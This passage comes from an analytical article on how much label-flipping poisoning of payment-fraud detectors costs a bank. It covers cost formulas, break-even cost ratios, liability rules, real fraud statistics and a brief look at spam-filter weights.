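where c_FP is again the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a missed detection. Suppose, as before, that a false alarm costs the bank 5 euros and a missed fraud 100. In a million payments, the clean detector raises about 35,600 false alarms, which cost 178,000 euros, and misses about 4,210 frauds, which cost 421,000. The total is 599,000 euros. (The counts differ slightly from those in the first table, which came from rounded rates.)

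This total leaves out costs that even a perfect detector would incur, such as the time investigators spend on actual frauds. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) shows that these costs are the same for every detector working on the same payments. The formula therefore gives the correct difference in cost between two detectors, but not the bank's total cost.

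Elkan describes how easily people confuse cash gains and losses with costs measured against the best possible decision. A German dataset of loan applicants comes with a cost table that assigns 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to turning away a good customer, and 0 to either correct decision. If the bank has one customer of each of the four kinds, it earns 1 on the good loan and loses 5 on the bad one, for a net loss of 4. If it instead lends to four customers who all repay, it gains 4, a difference of 8. Under the table, the difference is only 6. Elkan calls such a table erroneous, and it is wrong as a record of cash, but it still leads to the right decisions because it measures how much worse the bank did than a perfect lender would have done with the same applicants.

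### The poisoned detectors in euros

The same prices give these costs for the attacks with evenly spread label errors:

| Training labels | Cost of false alarms (euros) | Cost of missed frauds (euros) | Total (euros) | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 178,000 | 421,000 | 599,000 | 0.60 |
| 50% of frauds marked honest | 74,000 | 568,000 | 642,000 | 0.64 |
| 1% of honest payments marked fraud | 229,000 | 375,000 | 604,000 | 0.60 |
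| 4% of honest payments marked fraud | 933,000 | 132,000 | 1,065,000 | 1.07 |
| Enough flips to flag nothing | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.00 |
| Enough flips to flag everything | 4,950,000 | 0 | 4,950,000 | 4.95 |

The last column uses a measure that Ferrer (2022) recommends in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*. It divides a detector's cost by the cost of the cheapest policy that treats every payment the same, which for this bank is to flag nothing. A detector that scores above 1 is worse than no detector. Mislabelling 4% of the honest payments is enough to raise the bank's score above 1, even though the poisoned detector catches 87% of frauds.

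A missed fraud costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, but there are 99 honest payments for every fraud. Flagging every honest payment would therefore cost almost five times as much as missing every fraud. An attacker who wanted only to hurt this bank could do more damage by causing false alarms.

Hiding half the frauds improved the detector's accuracy but raised the bank's costs by 7%. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show why accuracy can mislead. Ranking detectors by accuracy is the same as ranking them by expected cost on the assumption that both errors are equally expensive. The researchers used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024, and found accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

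### Why small shifts cost little

Hiding half the frauds raises the bank's costs by just 7%, because the attack changes the bank's decision only on payments where the decision made little difference to cost.

A payment exactly at the cost-minimising threshold costs the same on average whether the bank flags it or not. For a payment with a probability p of being fraudulent, the wrong decision costs the bank an extra

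(c_FP + c_FN) × |p − t|,

or 105 × |p − 1/21| euros. With half the fraud labels flipped, the bank lets through about 22,300 payments that it used to flag, all with a probability of fraud between 4.8% and 9.5%. The average is 6.6%, so each wrong decision costs less than 2 euros and all of them together about 44,000.

A larger shift affects more payments and makes the average mistake more expensive, so the extra cost grows roughly with the square of the shift. Lowering the cut-off score from 1.80 to 1.70 costs the bank about 4,000 euros, and lowering it to 1.60 costs about 17,000. The curve of cost against threshold is flat at its lowest point. *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (v. Winterfeldt and Edwards, 1973), which works with payoffs instead of costs, calls the maxima "inevitably quite flat".

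### Where the flat minimum gives no protection

The 4% attack adds 467,000 euros, about 80 times as much as the 1% attack. The cost can rise quickly once the threshold is far from its best position.

Concentrated poisoning can be expensive even when it affects few payments. In the gift-card example, the thief makes the bank let through 5,000 payments that each have a 12% chance of being fraudulent. The bank misses 600 more frauds, which cost 60,000 euros, and saves 22,000 euros on false alarms, for a net loss of 38,000 euros. Raising the threshold to release the same number of payments would have cost about 1,600 euros.

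*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) separates these two kinds of loss. The first comes from using the model's scores poorly, and the operator can remove it by correcting the probabilities or the threshold. The second remains even with the best possible decisions from those scores, because the model gives the same score to cases whose true risks differ. The paper notes that much of the literature measures only the first kind. Evenly spread label errors cause the first kind, at least when data are plentiful, while the gift-card attack causes both.

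At these prices, a reasonable-looking response to the train-ticket attack costs the bank more than tolerating the extra false alarms. The attack makes the detector flag 20,000 ticket purchases, which raises the bank's total cost from 599,000 to about 661,000 euros. When the bank then raises its threshold to 9% to get rid of the extra false alarms, the total rises again, to about 698,000 euros.

The threshold may already have been wrong before the attack, in which case the cost curve was not flat at that point. Suppose the bank uses a threshold of 20%, perhaps because nobody recalculated it when costs changed. Its clean detector then costs 750,000 euros, and hiding half the frauds adds 118,000 euros instead of 44,000. Marking 4% of honest payments as fraud, which was very damaging at the right threshold, would save this bank 30,000 euros by lowering its effective threshold from 20% to 17%.

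### The break-even cost ratio

Most studies of poisoning report no costs, and an operator may not know its own very well. It can still work out how expensive a missed detection would have to be, relative to a false alarm, for an attack to do it harm. If an attack removes some false alarms and adds some missed detections, the two effects cancel when

c_FN / c_FP = false alarms removed / missed detections added.

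The same calculation works for attacks in the other direction, with the false alarms added on top and the missed detections prevented underneath.

| Effect of the attack | Change in false alarms | Change in missed frauds | The bank loses if a missed fraud costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of frauds marked honest | −20,800 | +1,480 | more than 14 false alarms |
| 1% of honest payments marked fraud | +10,200 | −450 | less than 23 false alarms |
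| 4% of honest payments marked fraud | +151,000 | −2,890 | less than 52 false alarms |
| Detector flags nothing | −35,600 | +5,790 | more than 6 false alarms |
| Detector flags everything | +954,000 | −4,210 | less than 227 false alarms |

A bank that believed a missed fraud cost it only ten times as much as a false alarm would therefore gain from having half its fraud labels flipped, but only because the 4.8% threshold was already too low for it. The bank could have done better by raising the threshold.

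Applying this to a published experiment requires the base rate as well as the two error rates. The break-even ratio is the change in FPR divided by the change in FNR, multiplied by the number of harmless cases for each harmful one. If an attack lowers the FPR by one point and raises the FNR by five, the break-even ratio is about 20 when 1% of cases are harmful, but only 0.2 when half of them are. So a balanced test set can make an attack that causes missed detections look much worse than it would be in use.

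When the cost ratio is uncertain, a range represents the expected cost more accurately than a single figure. If a false alarm costs 5 euros and a missed fraud costs between 50 and 150, hiding half the frauds could do anything from saving the bank 30,000 euros to costing it 117,000. Flores, Schiff and colleagues recommend averaging over the plausible range of cost ratios, but object to standard scores that average over every possible ratio, including absurd ones.

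*When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026), a study of Bitcoin fraud detectors, had no transaction amounts, so it tested four cost ratios, in which a missed fraud costs 1, 5, 10 or 100 times as much as a false alarm. It reports both that a random forest was best or joint best at all four ratios and that models with higher recall overtook it as the ratio rose, which is inconsistent. The second claim would be expected if the forest missed more frauds than the other models but raised fewer false alarms.

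### When the cost of a miss depends on the amount

A fixed price of 100 euros treats a stolen coffee and a stolen car as the same loss. Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, instead charge the bank the full amount of any fraud it lets through, and a fixed handling cost for every payment it flags, whether fraudulent or honest. The cost-minimising threshold for a payment is then

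t = handling cost / amount.

As in Elkan's card example, larger payments get lower thresholds. With a handling cost of 10 euros, the threshold is 1% for a payment of 1,000 euros and 50% for one of 20 euros. Payments under 10 euros are never worth flagging.

Two detectors with the same FNR can leave the bank with very different losses. Suppose that 9,000 of the bank's 10,000 frauds are for 40 euros each and the other 1,000 are for 640 each, which keeps the average at 100. The bank loses 168,000 euros with a detector that misses 4,200 of the small frauds. A detector that misses all the large frauds and 3,200 small ones also has an FNR of 42%, but the bank loses 768,000 euros. If an attacker hid 300 large frauds while the detector happened to catch 300 more small ones, the FNR would stay the same but the bank would lose another 180,000 euros.

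Real amounts vary at least as much. In a public dataset of European card payments from September 2013, about a third of the frauds that Höppner and colleagues used were for less than 1.10 euros. Missing one of these raises the FNR as much as missing a theft of a thousand euros. Even a small fraud may cost more than its amount, though, if it is missed and the thief keeps using the card.

A fixed cost per missed fraud can also be far too low. In the Milan experiments, the greedy attacker, with no knowledge of the SVM detector, got about 113 frauds past it and stole 349,876 euros, or roughly 3,100 euros per fraud. A fixed cost of 100 euros per fraud would have put the bank's loss at about 11,300 euros.

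Thresholds that depend on the payment amount also change the effect of poisoning. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that with a single threshold, a model's probabilities only have to put each case on the correct side of it. A bank that follows Höppner and colleagues' rule uses a different threshold for each amount, so it needs accurate probabilities over most of the scale.

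False fraud labels are especially damaging to such a bank. If a share *a* of honest payments carries a fraud label, the learned probability of fraud is at least *a*, so the bank flags every payment larger than the handling cost divided by *a*. With a handling cost of 10 euros, it would flag every payment above 1,000 euros if 1% of honest payments were mislabelled, and every payment above 250 euros if 4% were. The 1% attack barely hurt the bank with a fixed threshold of 4.8%, but it would make this bank block all of the largest purchases.

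### Scoring detectors in dollars

In *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, Wu (2026) measured card-fraud detectors by the money they catch. With no attacker in the study, Wu examined whether a bank should use payment amounts when training a model or only afterwards, when deciding which alerts to review first. Wu assumed that investigators can review a fixed share of payments, and reported dollar recall (the share of all fraudulent dollars that are flagged) and dollar precision (the share of flagged dollars that are fraudulent).

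The more informative of the two datasets contains real online purchases from the payment company Vesta. Its test set had 118,108 payments, of which 4,064 were fraudulent. Reviewing the 1% of payments with the highest fraud scores from an ordinary gradient-boosted model would have caught 18.8% of the fraudulent dollars, and 89% of the dollars reviewed would have been fraudulent. Giving fraud cases more weight in training, a common remedy for rare classes, lowered the share of fraudulent dollars caught to 15.5%. Distributing the same total weight according to the logarithm of each fraud's amount raised it to 18.0%.

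Changing the order of the alerts made a much bigger difference. When Wu multiplied each score from the ordinary model by the payment's amount and flagged the 1% with the highest products, dollar recall doubled to 38.4%. Dollar precision fell to 33%, so two thirds of the money held up for review belonged to honest customers. Multiplying by the square root of the amount instead kept most of the gain, with a dollar recall of 33.5%, and did less damage to the ranking of fraudulent and honest payments.

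On the other dataset, which is synthetic, the ordinary model already caught 99% of the fraudulent dollars within the same review budget, leaving little room for improvement. Wu warns against expecting a live system to do as well.

Dollar recall is closer to a bank's losses than ordinary recall, but it isn't an expected cost. Wu leaves out the cost of reviews, the money the bank recovers and the annoyance to customers, so the study doesn't show whether doubling dollar recall was worth the drop in precision. Multiplying a score by an amount gives an expected loss only if the score is an accurate probability, and Wu notes that these scores are not. Poisoning could make them even less accurate.

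### The cost metric in the Milan study

Paladini and colleagues chose and tuned their detectors with a measure they call C-Accuracy, which "estimates the saved costs" of the bank. It is

1 − (FP + k × FN) / (harmless cases + k × harmful cases),

where FP and FN are the numbers of false alarms and missed frauds, and k is the price of a missed fraud in false alarms. To avoid choosing k arbitrarily, they set it to the number of legitimate payments per fraud.

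With that choice, the formula reduces to 1 − (FPR + FNR) / 2, which is balanced accuracy. The weight depends only on how rare fraud is, not on how much money each error loses. Ferrer points out that balanced measures in general set the cost of each error to the inverse of its class's frequency. In the Milan data, fraud made up 0.73% of the older set of transfers and 1.02% of the newer one, so the metric counts a missed fraud as equal to about 136 false alarms in the first and 97 in the second. If fraud became half as common, the weight on a missed fraud would roughly double, even if the bank's loss from each one stayed the same.

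Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes on the rarer class often cost more, so balancing the classes may happen to reduce costs. It can also increase them. If the bank in the main example minimised the average of its FPR and FNR, its errors would cost 944,000 euros, compared with 599,000 at the right threshold and a million with no detector.

The choice of weight also affects which Milan detector looks best. By C-Accuracy, the random forest narrowly beats the SVM, 93.2% to 92.9%. It catches 93.7% of frauds to the SVM's 90.2%, but its FPR is 7.3% instead of 4.4%. If a missed fraud costs 20 times as much as a false alarm and 1% of transactions are fraudulent, the forest's errors would cost about a third more than the SVM's. Paladini and colleagues set the thresholds with C-Accuracy in mind, so this comparison doesn't show how the detectors would perform if tuned for that cost ratio.

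Their results under attack do not depend on k in the same way, because they counted the stolen euros separately. The greedy attacker with no knowledge stole about 285,000 euros less from customers protected by the forest than from those protected by the SVM. At the rates measured before the attack, the forest would have raised roughly 4,900 more false alarms over the two-month test. Each false alarm would have to cost nearly 60 euros for these to outweigh the difference in thefts. The forest may therefore cost more than the SVM in ordinary months and less during such an attack.

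### Whose costs count

The formula includes only one party's costs, usually the operator's, which can be very different from the attacker's gain. In the gift-card attack, thieves get another 60,000 euros' worth of gift cards, but the bank is only 38,000 euros worse off because it saves 22,000 euros by no longer stopping 4,400 honest buyers, who also benefit. The thieves' profit may be well below 60,000 euros if they have to sell the cards at a discount.

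An attacker who causes false alarms may gain no money. The train-ticket attack costs the bank 62,000 euros and blocks 19,640 honest purchases from the ticket seller, the intended victim. If the average ticket cost 50 euros, those purchases would be worth 982,000 euros, though some customers would pay another way. The bank's calculation does not include the seller's losses.

Leaving out other people's costs also changes which threshold looks best. Suppose each blocked honest payment costs the seller 10 euros in lost profit, on top of the 5 euros it costs the bank. Counting both their costs, a missed fraud costs less than seven times as much as a false alarm, and the best threshold is 13% instead of 4.8%. Hiding half the frauds would then cost the bank 44,000 euros but reduce the combined costs by about 165,000 euros, because the bank was already blocking too many honest payments. Who pays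 for each error depends on liability rules and contracts, so two banks with identical detectors can have good reason to set different thresholds.

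## What each error costs in payment fraud

The bank example assumes that a false alarm costs 5 euros and a missed fraud costs 100. Official statistics show roughly how much thieves take when a fraud gets through. Nobody publishes comparable figures for false alarms, so a bank has to estimate their cost from a few studies and a lot of guesswork.

### How much fraud gets through

Payment fraud in the European Economic Area came to 4.2 billion euros in 2024, 17% more than in 2023, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank. Bank transfers accounted for 2.5 billion of this and card payments for 1.3 billion. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, puts UK losses in 2025 at £1.28 billion, including £595 million of card fraud and £576 million that victims themselves sent to fraudsters. In the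 United States, the Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* gives fraud figures only for debit cards from large banks, and the latest are for 2023.

| Card fraud | EEA, 2024 | UK, 2025 | US debit cards, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card spending | 0.033% | 0.057% | 0.176% |
| Average fraud | 76 euros per payment | £158 per card | roughly $65 to $130 per payment |
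| Share of losses borne by cardholders | 38% | almost none | 22% |

The averages measure slightly different things. UK Finance counts defrauded cards, so its £158 average per card may include several payments. A detector that misses the first fraudulent payment on a card can therefore cost the bank more than that one payment.

The US rate is also much higher than the European ones. Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed found the same pattern in 2026 when she compared only online and other remote card payments. Fraud accounted for 0.10% of that spending in the EEA, 0.19% in Australia, and more than 0.19% on both kinds of US debit network.

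Fraud is far rarer than the 1% in the bank example. Only 0.015% of card payments in the EEA by number are fraudulent, or about one in 6,500. The rate for remote card payments is 0.068%, or about one in 1,500. At a fraud rate of 0.015% and a cost ratio of 20, the example's detector would catch only 3% of frauds, so real detectors must be much better at separating fraud from honest payments. UK Finance says banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025, although that figure measures money rather than payments and includes the effect of other security measures.

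Rarer fraud also raises the total cost of false alarms relative to that of missed fraud. For the example bank, flagging every payment costs about five times as much as missing every fraud. At the EEA's card fraud rate, it would cost about 325 times as much.

### What a missed fraud costs

A missed fraud costs a bank whatever part of the stolen money it can't recover or pass on to someone else. The bank also has to handle the dispute, and it may lose the customer. The evidence for these costs is uneven, and it is worse for false alarms:

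| Error | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missed fraud | Amount stolen | Measured in official statistics |
| Missed fraud | Money recovered | Roughly measured |
| Missed fraud | Investigation and dispute fees | Mostly guessed |
| Missed fraud | Customer who leaves | Measured at one large US bank |
| False alarm | Analyst's time | Mostly guessed |
| False alarm | Card fee the bank doesn't earn | Fee measured, share of sales lost guessed |
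| False alarm | Merchant's lost profit | Guessed |
| False alarm | Customer who changes card | Surveys only |

UK Finance reports losses before any recoveries. The EBA and ECB also collect data on the losses left with banks and customers. For bank transfers, these losses were 2.2 billion euros in 2024, compared with 2.5 billion in fraudulent transfers, which suggests that about an eighth of the money was recovered. For cards, the losses were about as large as the fraud. These comparisons are rough because firms may record a loss some time after the fraud.

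Handling costs are harder to estimate. The Federal Reserve found that fraud prevention makes up about a fifth of the largest debit card issuers' costs, and cardholders' inquiries make up nearly a third. Total costs across all the issuers it surveyed average about 13 cents per payment. These figures don't give the cost of investigating one missed fraud, because fraud prevention covers every payment and many inquiries have nothing to do with fraud.

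The evidence on customers who leave is better. *Security, Fraudulent transactions and Customer Loyalty* (Somanchi and Telang, 2016) uses five years of records from a large US bank to compare fraud victims with similar customers who were not victims. The victims were 3 percentage points more likely to close all their accounts within six months, even though the bank had refunded them. If a customer is worth 1,000 euros in future profit, this adds 30 euros to the cost of each missed fraud that a customer reports.

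The size of this effect seems to depend on whether the bank can identify who was responsible. Roddel (2025), in *Banks that identify fraudsters increase loyalty, retain more defrauded customers*, describes a later study by Kanuri, Somanchi and Telang of 422,953 customers. Victims left 40% more often than other customers when the bank could not name a culprit, and 62% less often when it could. In the 2016 analysis, the cases with a known culprit included merchants' mistakes and charges made by relatives. If the later study used similar categories, part of the difference may be because the incidents with a known culprit were milder. The 2016 analysis found a stronger effect among long-standing customers, while the later study found a stronger effect among newer ones.

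### What a false alarm costs

When a bank blocks an honest debit card payment, it loses the interchange fee that the merchant's bank would have paid it. The fee averages 22 to 24 cents for large US issuers, according to the Federal Reserve. An analyst's time may easily cost more, and the merchant's lost profit is usually larger too.

There is little independent evidence on wrongly declined payments. Ali (2020), in *Investigation of 3-D Secure's Model for Fraud Detection*, made test purchases on two websites while varying the computer, the amount and the region. In the card's home region, fewer than 5% of ordinary purchases failed, but about 40% did when one factor was unusual. In a foreign region, about 60% failed even without any other change. These declines stopped no fraud, because the purchases were tests. But the tests were not a sample of what real customers buy, so the failure rates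 don't show how often banks decline honest customers.

*Declined card transactions* puts the decline rate for online card payments in the EEA and the UK at 10% for domestic purchases and 18% for cross-border ones, and the value of the declined payments at 60 billion euros a year. That total doesn't measure false positives alone, because it includes technical failures and payments that the bank was right to refuse.

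The widely quoted figures for false declines come from consultancies and from firms that sell fraud prevention. Javelin, a research firm, estimated in 2015 that 15% of US cardholders had had a payment wrongly declined in the past year, and put the value of those payments at 118 billion dollars. Of those cardholders, 39% said they had abandoned the card. Datos Insights' *The Smart Approval Advantage* (2026) puts the worldwide cost of false declines in 2025 at 213 billion dollars. ClearSale's *The Lifetime Impact of Ecommerce False Declines, Generation by Generation* gives 443 billion a year, about twice as much, but ClearSale sells fraud protection to online shops and has an interest in a high number.

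The common comparison of such totals with fraud losses is misleading, because many customers whose sales are blocked try again or use another card, and the issuer loses only a small fee on the rest. If half of Javelin's 118 billion dollars never went through and the fee was 1.75%, issuers would have lost about 1 billion dollars. Javelin's estimate of card fraud was 9 billion.

### A Spanish bank's errors in euros

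An older study shows how much depends on such assumptions. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2017) compared the fraud scores the Spanish bank BBVA was using with those of a new model on 1.85 million card payments. It counted the full amount of every missed fraud as a loss to the bank. For false alarms, it assumed that half of the blocked sales would go through on the second try and that the bank would lose a 1.75% fee on the rest.

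| Detector | False alarms | Their cost (euros) | Missed frauds | Their cost (euros) | Total (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBVA's system | 289,124 | 319,000 | 4,741 | 125,000 | 445,000 |
| New model, first version | 53,592 | 39,000 | 5,247 | 639,000 | 678,000 |
| New model, adjusted for amounts | 133,254 | 184,000 | 4,729 | 72,000 | 255,000 |

The first version of the new model cut false alarms by more than 80% and missed only 11% more frauds, but it would have cost the bank more because the frauds it missed were much larger. Wedge and colleagues then multiplied each fraud probability by the payment's amount, as Wu did in the later study of dollar recall, and chose a new threshold. The revised model lost some of the reduction in false alarms but would have cost about 190,000 euros less than BBVA's system.

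With BBVA's system, a false alarm cost about 1.10 euros and a missed fraud about 26 euros, or 24 times as much. With the adjusted model, a missed fraud cost 11 times as much as a false alarm. The cost of an error therefore depends partly on the detector, because different detectors misclassify different payments.

The estimated cost of a false alarm is low because it leaves out analysts' time and any effect on customer retention, which Wedge and colleagues still planned to measure. If an analyst paid 30 euros an hour spent one minute on each of the old system's false alarms, that would add 145,000 euros, more than the cost of all its missed frauds. On the other hand, the fee of 1.75% looks too high for a European bank. EU law has capped interchange on consumer cards at 0.2% for debit and 0.3% for credit since late 2015. At 0.3%, the new model's advantage would shrink from 190,000 euros to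 about 77,000.

The test also included only cards with at least one fraudulent payment. About 2.3% of the payments on these cards were fraudulent, compared with 0.014% in BBVA's full records. In normal use, the bank would process far more legitimate payments for each fraudulent one, so false alarms would probably make up a larger share of its costs.

### Who pays for a missed fraud

After a chargeback, card networks' rules decide whether the card's issuer or the merchant pays. The merchant generally pays for online purchases, unless the issuer confirmed the cardholder's identity through a system such as 3-D Secure. The issuer more often pays when someone uses a stolen chip card in a shop. Federal Reserve figures fit this pattern. Merchants bore 65% of the losses from remote debit card fraud in 2023, while issuers bore 49% of the losses from lost and stolen cards.

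Across all types of debit card fraud, merchants' share of losses rose from 38% in 2011 to 50% in 2023, while issuers' share fell from 60% to 28%. The Merchants Payments Coalition's *Visa, Mastercard Push Fraud Costs Onto Merchants* blames the card networks and adds that merchants already help pay for fraud through card fees. The Federal Reserve attributes much of the rise to the growth of online shopping, where merchants have long borne most of the losses. Merchants' share of losses on remote payments fell slightly over the period.

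In the US, Regulation E limits how much customers can lose to unauthorised debit card payments and electronic transfers, which are those made by someone else without the customer's permission. If a card is stolen, the customer is liable for at most 50 dollars if they report it within two business days of finding out, and up to 500 dollars if they report it later. Their liability can be higher if they overlook fraudulent transfers on a statement for more than 60 days. The rule generally doesn't protect customers whom a fraudster has persuaded to send the money themselves.

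Since 7 October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of such scams, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. The rule covers transfers between UK accounts and excludes customers who were grossly negligent or took part in the fraud. In its first year, victims got back 88% of the losses it covered, according to UK Finance. Computer Weekly puts the amount reimbursed at £173 million, which implies covered losses of only about £197 million. Across all authorised scams, including those outside the rule, banks returned £354 million in 2025, or 61% of losses, according to the consultancy Neopay.

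In the EU, banks have to refund unauthorised payments unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, although customers may have to bear the first 50 euros. In 2024, however, customers bore 38% of card losses and 85% of losses on bank transfers. The EBA and ECB suggest that some countries interpret "authorisation" and "gross negligence" in ways that leave customers with the loss. Irish providers bore more than 80% of card losses, while in Slovakia, Slovenia, Hungary and Lithuania customers often bore more than 70%.

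The EU's new payment services regulation, which negotiators provisionally agreed in November 2025, moves more of this cost to providers. Once it applies, a provider will have to refund a customer who was tricked by someone posing as that provider, as long as the customer reports the fraud to the police. Providers will also be liable for losses if they lack proper fraud prevention. In some circumstances, they will be able to reclaim money from online platforms that failed to remove fraudulent content.

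Liability rules probably affect the training data as well. Customers' fraud reports give the bank correct labels, but customers who don't expect a refund may not bother to report. The bank may then label the fraud as an honest payment.

### How liability changes the threshold

For example, a customer might pay 200 euros online for goods that cost the merchant 160. Blocking the purchase if it is legitimate costs the issuer 4 euros in lost fees and staff time, and the merchant 40 euros in profit. Allowing it if it is fraudulent costs the issuer 10 euros for the dispute, plus whatever part of the 200 euros it has to bear.

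| Who bears the 200 euros | Issuer's cost of a missed fraud (euros) | Cost ratio | Issuer's best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | 210 | 52.5 | 1.9% |
| Issuer and another party, half each | 110 | 27.5 | 3.5% |
| Merchant or customer | 10 | 2.5 | 29% |

If the purchase has a 10% chance of being fraudulent, the issuer should block it when the issuer has to pay at least half of the loss and let it through when somebody else pays, even though the purchase and the detector are the same.

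Changing who is liable doesn't change the total loss. If the fraud gets through, the issuer and merchant together lose 170 euros (160 in goods and 10 for the dispute). Blocking an honest purchase costs them 44 euros between them. The threshold with the lowest combined cost is 44/214, or about 21%, whoever is liable. From the merchant's point of view, an issuer blocks too many purchases if it bears the whole loss and too few if it bears none.

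The threshold also determines how much poison an attacker needs. With evenly spread label errors, the detector flags every payment once the share of honest payments labelled as fraud reaches t, which is 1.9% if the issuer is liable and 29% if the merchant is. To make the detector flag nothing, an attacker would have to get 98% of frauds labelled as honest if the issuer is liable, but only 71% if the merchant is. Making the issuer liable therefore makes it easier for an attacker to cause false alarms in the issuer's detector and harder to cause missed frauds.

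### When analysts can check only some of the alerts

At many banks, analysts review alerts before the bank decides what to do, and they have time to review only a limited number. Extra false alarms take up that time and cause the bank to miss more fraud, even if it doesn't change its threshold.

Suppose the example bank's analysts can check 1,000 alerts a day, and the bank lets through any payment they don't check. The clean detector raises 1,000 alerts a day, of which 140 are frauds. Poisoning adds 500 false alarms a day.

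| Alerts that analysts check | Frauds caught per day | FNR |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, before the attack | 140 | 42% |
| 1,000 of 1,500, in order of arrival | 93 | 61% |
| 1,000 with the highest scores, new false alarms at the top | 108 | 55% |
| 1,000 with the highest scores, new false alarms at the bottom | 140 | 42% |

Checking the highest-scoring alerts first limits the damage, because the genuine alerts that analysts skip are the least suspicious ones. The attack does no harm here if its false alarms score lower than everything else in the queue.

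If analysts review alerts in the order they arrive and have no spare time, each of the first few extra false alarms takes the place of an average alert, which has a 14% chance of being a fraud. At 100 euros per missed fraud, leaving that alert unreviewed costs the bank 14 euros on average, nearly three times the 5 euros the bank assumed for a false alarm.

Higher precision lets a team with a fixed workload find more fraud. In the BBVA figures, about 117 of every 1,000 alerts from the old system would have been frauds, compared with about 223 from the adjusted new model.

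A bank could instead hold every flagged payment until someone checks it. This would prevent the extra missed frauds, but honest customers would have to wait. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* also warns that too many false alarms can make alerts unusable for screening payments in real time.

### Who loses from each kind of poisoning

The 200-euro purchase gives a rough idea of which error matters more to the issuer and which to the merchant. If about one remote payment in 1,500 is fraudulent, raising the FPR by one percentage point adds about 15 false alarms for every fraud. If every payment were like the 200-euro purchase, those false alarms would cost the issuer about 59 euros and the merchant about 590.

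An issuer that has to refund the customer would lose 210 euros if its detector missed that fraud, so an attack that hides most frauds would hurt it more than a small rise in the FPR. If the merchant is liable, the issuer loses only 10 euros on the fraud, and even a small rise in the FPR is worse. False alarms hurt the merchant more whether or not it is liable. A liable merchant loses 160 euros in goods on the missed fraud, much less than the 590 euros it loses to false alarms, and the missed fraud would still be the smaller loss if half of the blocked customers paid in some other way.

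Missed fraud costs customers most when they bear the loss themselves, as they usually do with fraudulent bank transfers in the EEA. When the bank refunds them, false alarms may be the bigger nuisance, and occasionally they cause more serious harm. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank entitled to act on suspicion* describes a New Zealand customer whose repeated attempts to pay set off her bank's fraud detection. Meta then blocked her accounts for several months, which she said seriously affected her start-up. The bank offered her 5,000 dollars, but the ombudsman found that the bank had been entitled to act on its suspicion.

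A thief wants fraud to go undetected, so the best target may be an issuer that can pass its losses on to merchants and therefore has less reason to block doubtful payments.

When a saboteur causes false alarms, the issuer loses only 4 euros for every 40 that the merchant loses, so the issuer has little reason to investigate. Cardholders tend to complain about missed fraud, but a customer whose payment is wrongly declined may use another card instead of complaining.

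A thief might also want false alarms if the bank's analysts were already fully occupied. In the example where analysts check alerts in order of arrival, 500 extra false alarms a day let through 47 more frauds, although other thieves might have committed many of those.

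## How the costs differ in other applications

The example bank's best threshold is 4.8% because a false alarm costs it 5 euros and a missed fraud costs it 100. Other operators have different costs and base rates, so the same poisoning can do them much more or much less harm.

Comparing the threshold with the base rate gives a rough guide. Raising the FPR by one percentage point costs an operator more than raising the FNR by one point when

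(1 − base rate) × c_FP > base rate × c_FN,

which is the same as

c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN) > base rate.

The left-hand side is the cost-minimising threshold, t. A point of FPR therefore costs more than a point of FNR if t is above the base rate, and less if t is below it. The bank's threshold of 4.8% is above its fraud rate of 1%, and a point of FPR costs it about five times as much as a point of FNR. This comparison is only a rough guide, because attacks seldom change both rates by the same amount and t reflects only the costs that the operator counts.

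Measured costs are scarce outside payments. The Dutch and Michigan governments have published what they paid to people they wrongly accused of benefit fraud. For email and medicine, researchers set the weights by judging how bad each error is.

### Email filtering

If a filter deletes a legitimate message, the recipient may never learn that it existed, and the sender may wait for an answer that doesn't come. A spam message that gets through usually wastes a few seconds of the recipient's time, though a fraudulent one can do far more harm. Neither error does much direct harm to the email provider.

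In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues gave a lost legitimate message 1, 9 or 999 times the weight of a missed spam. (The bank's cost ratio is inverted, with the missed detection in the numerator.) These weights correspond to thresholds of 50%, 90% and 99.9%, and the right one depends on what happens to a blocked message. The researchers thought 999 reasonable if the filter deletes the message. If the filter returns it and asks the sender to resend it to a private address, they suggested 9, or 1 if the recipient doesn't mind giving the sender this extra work. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* adds a milder case, in which the filter only marks suspected spam and leaves it in the mailbox.

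The figure 999 comes from a 1998 experiment. It reflects how unacceptable most users would find losing a real message, and nobody derived it from actual losses.

Androutsopoulos and colleagues tested their filter on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The rates they published imply these counts for four of the versions they tried:

| Weight of a lost message | Legitimate messages lost | Spam missed | Cost compared with no filter |
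|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 83 | 18% |
| 9 | 2 | 104 | 25% |
| 999 | 2 | 126 | 440% |
| 999, different settings | 0 | 175 | 36% |

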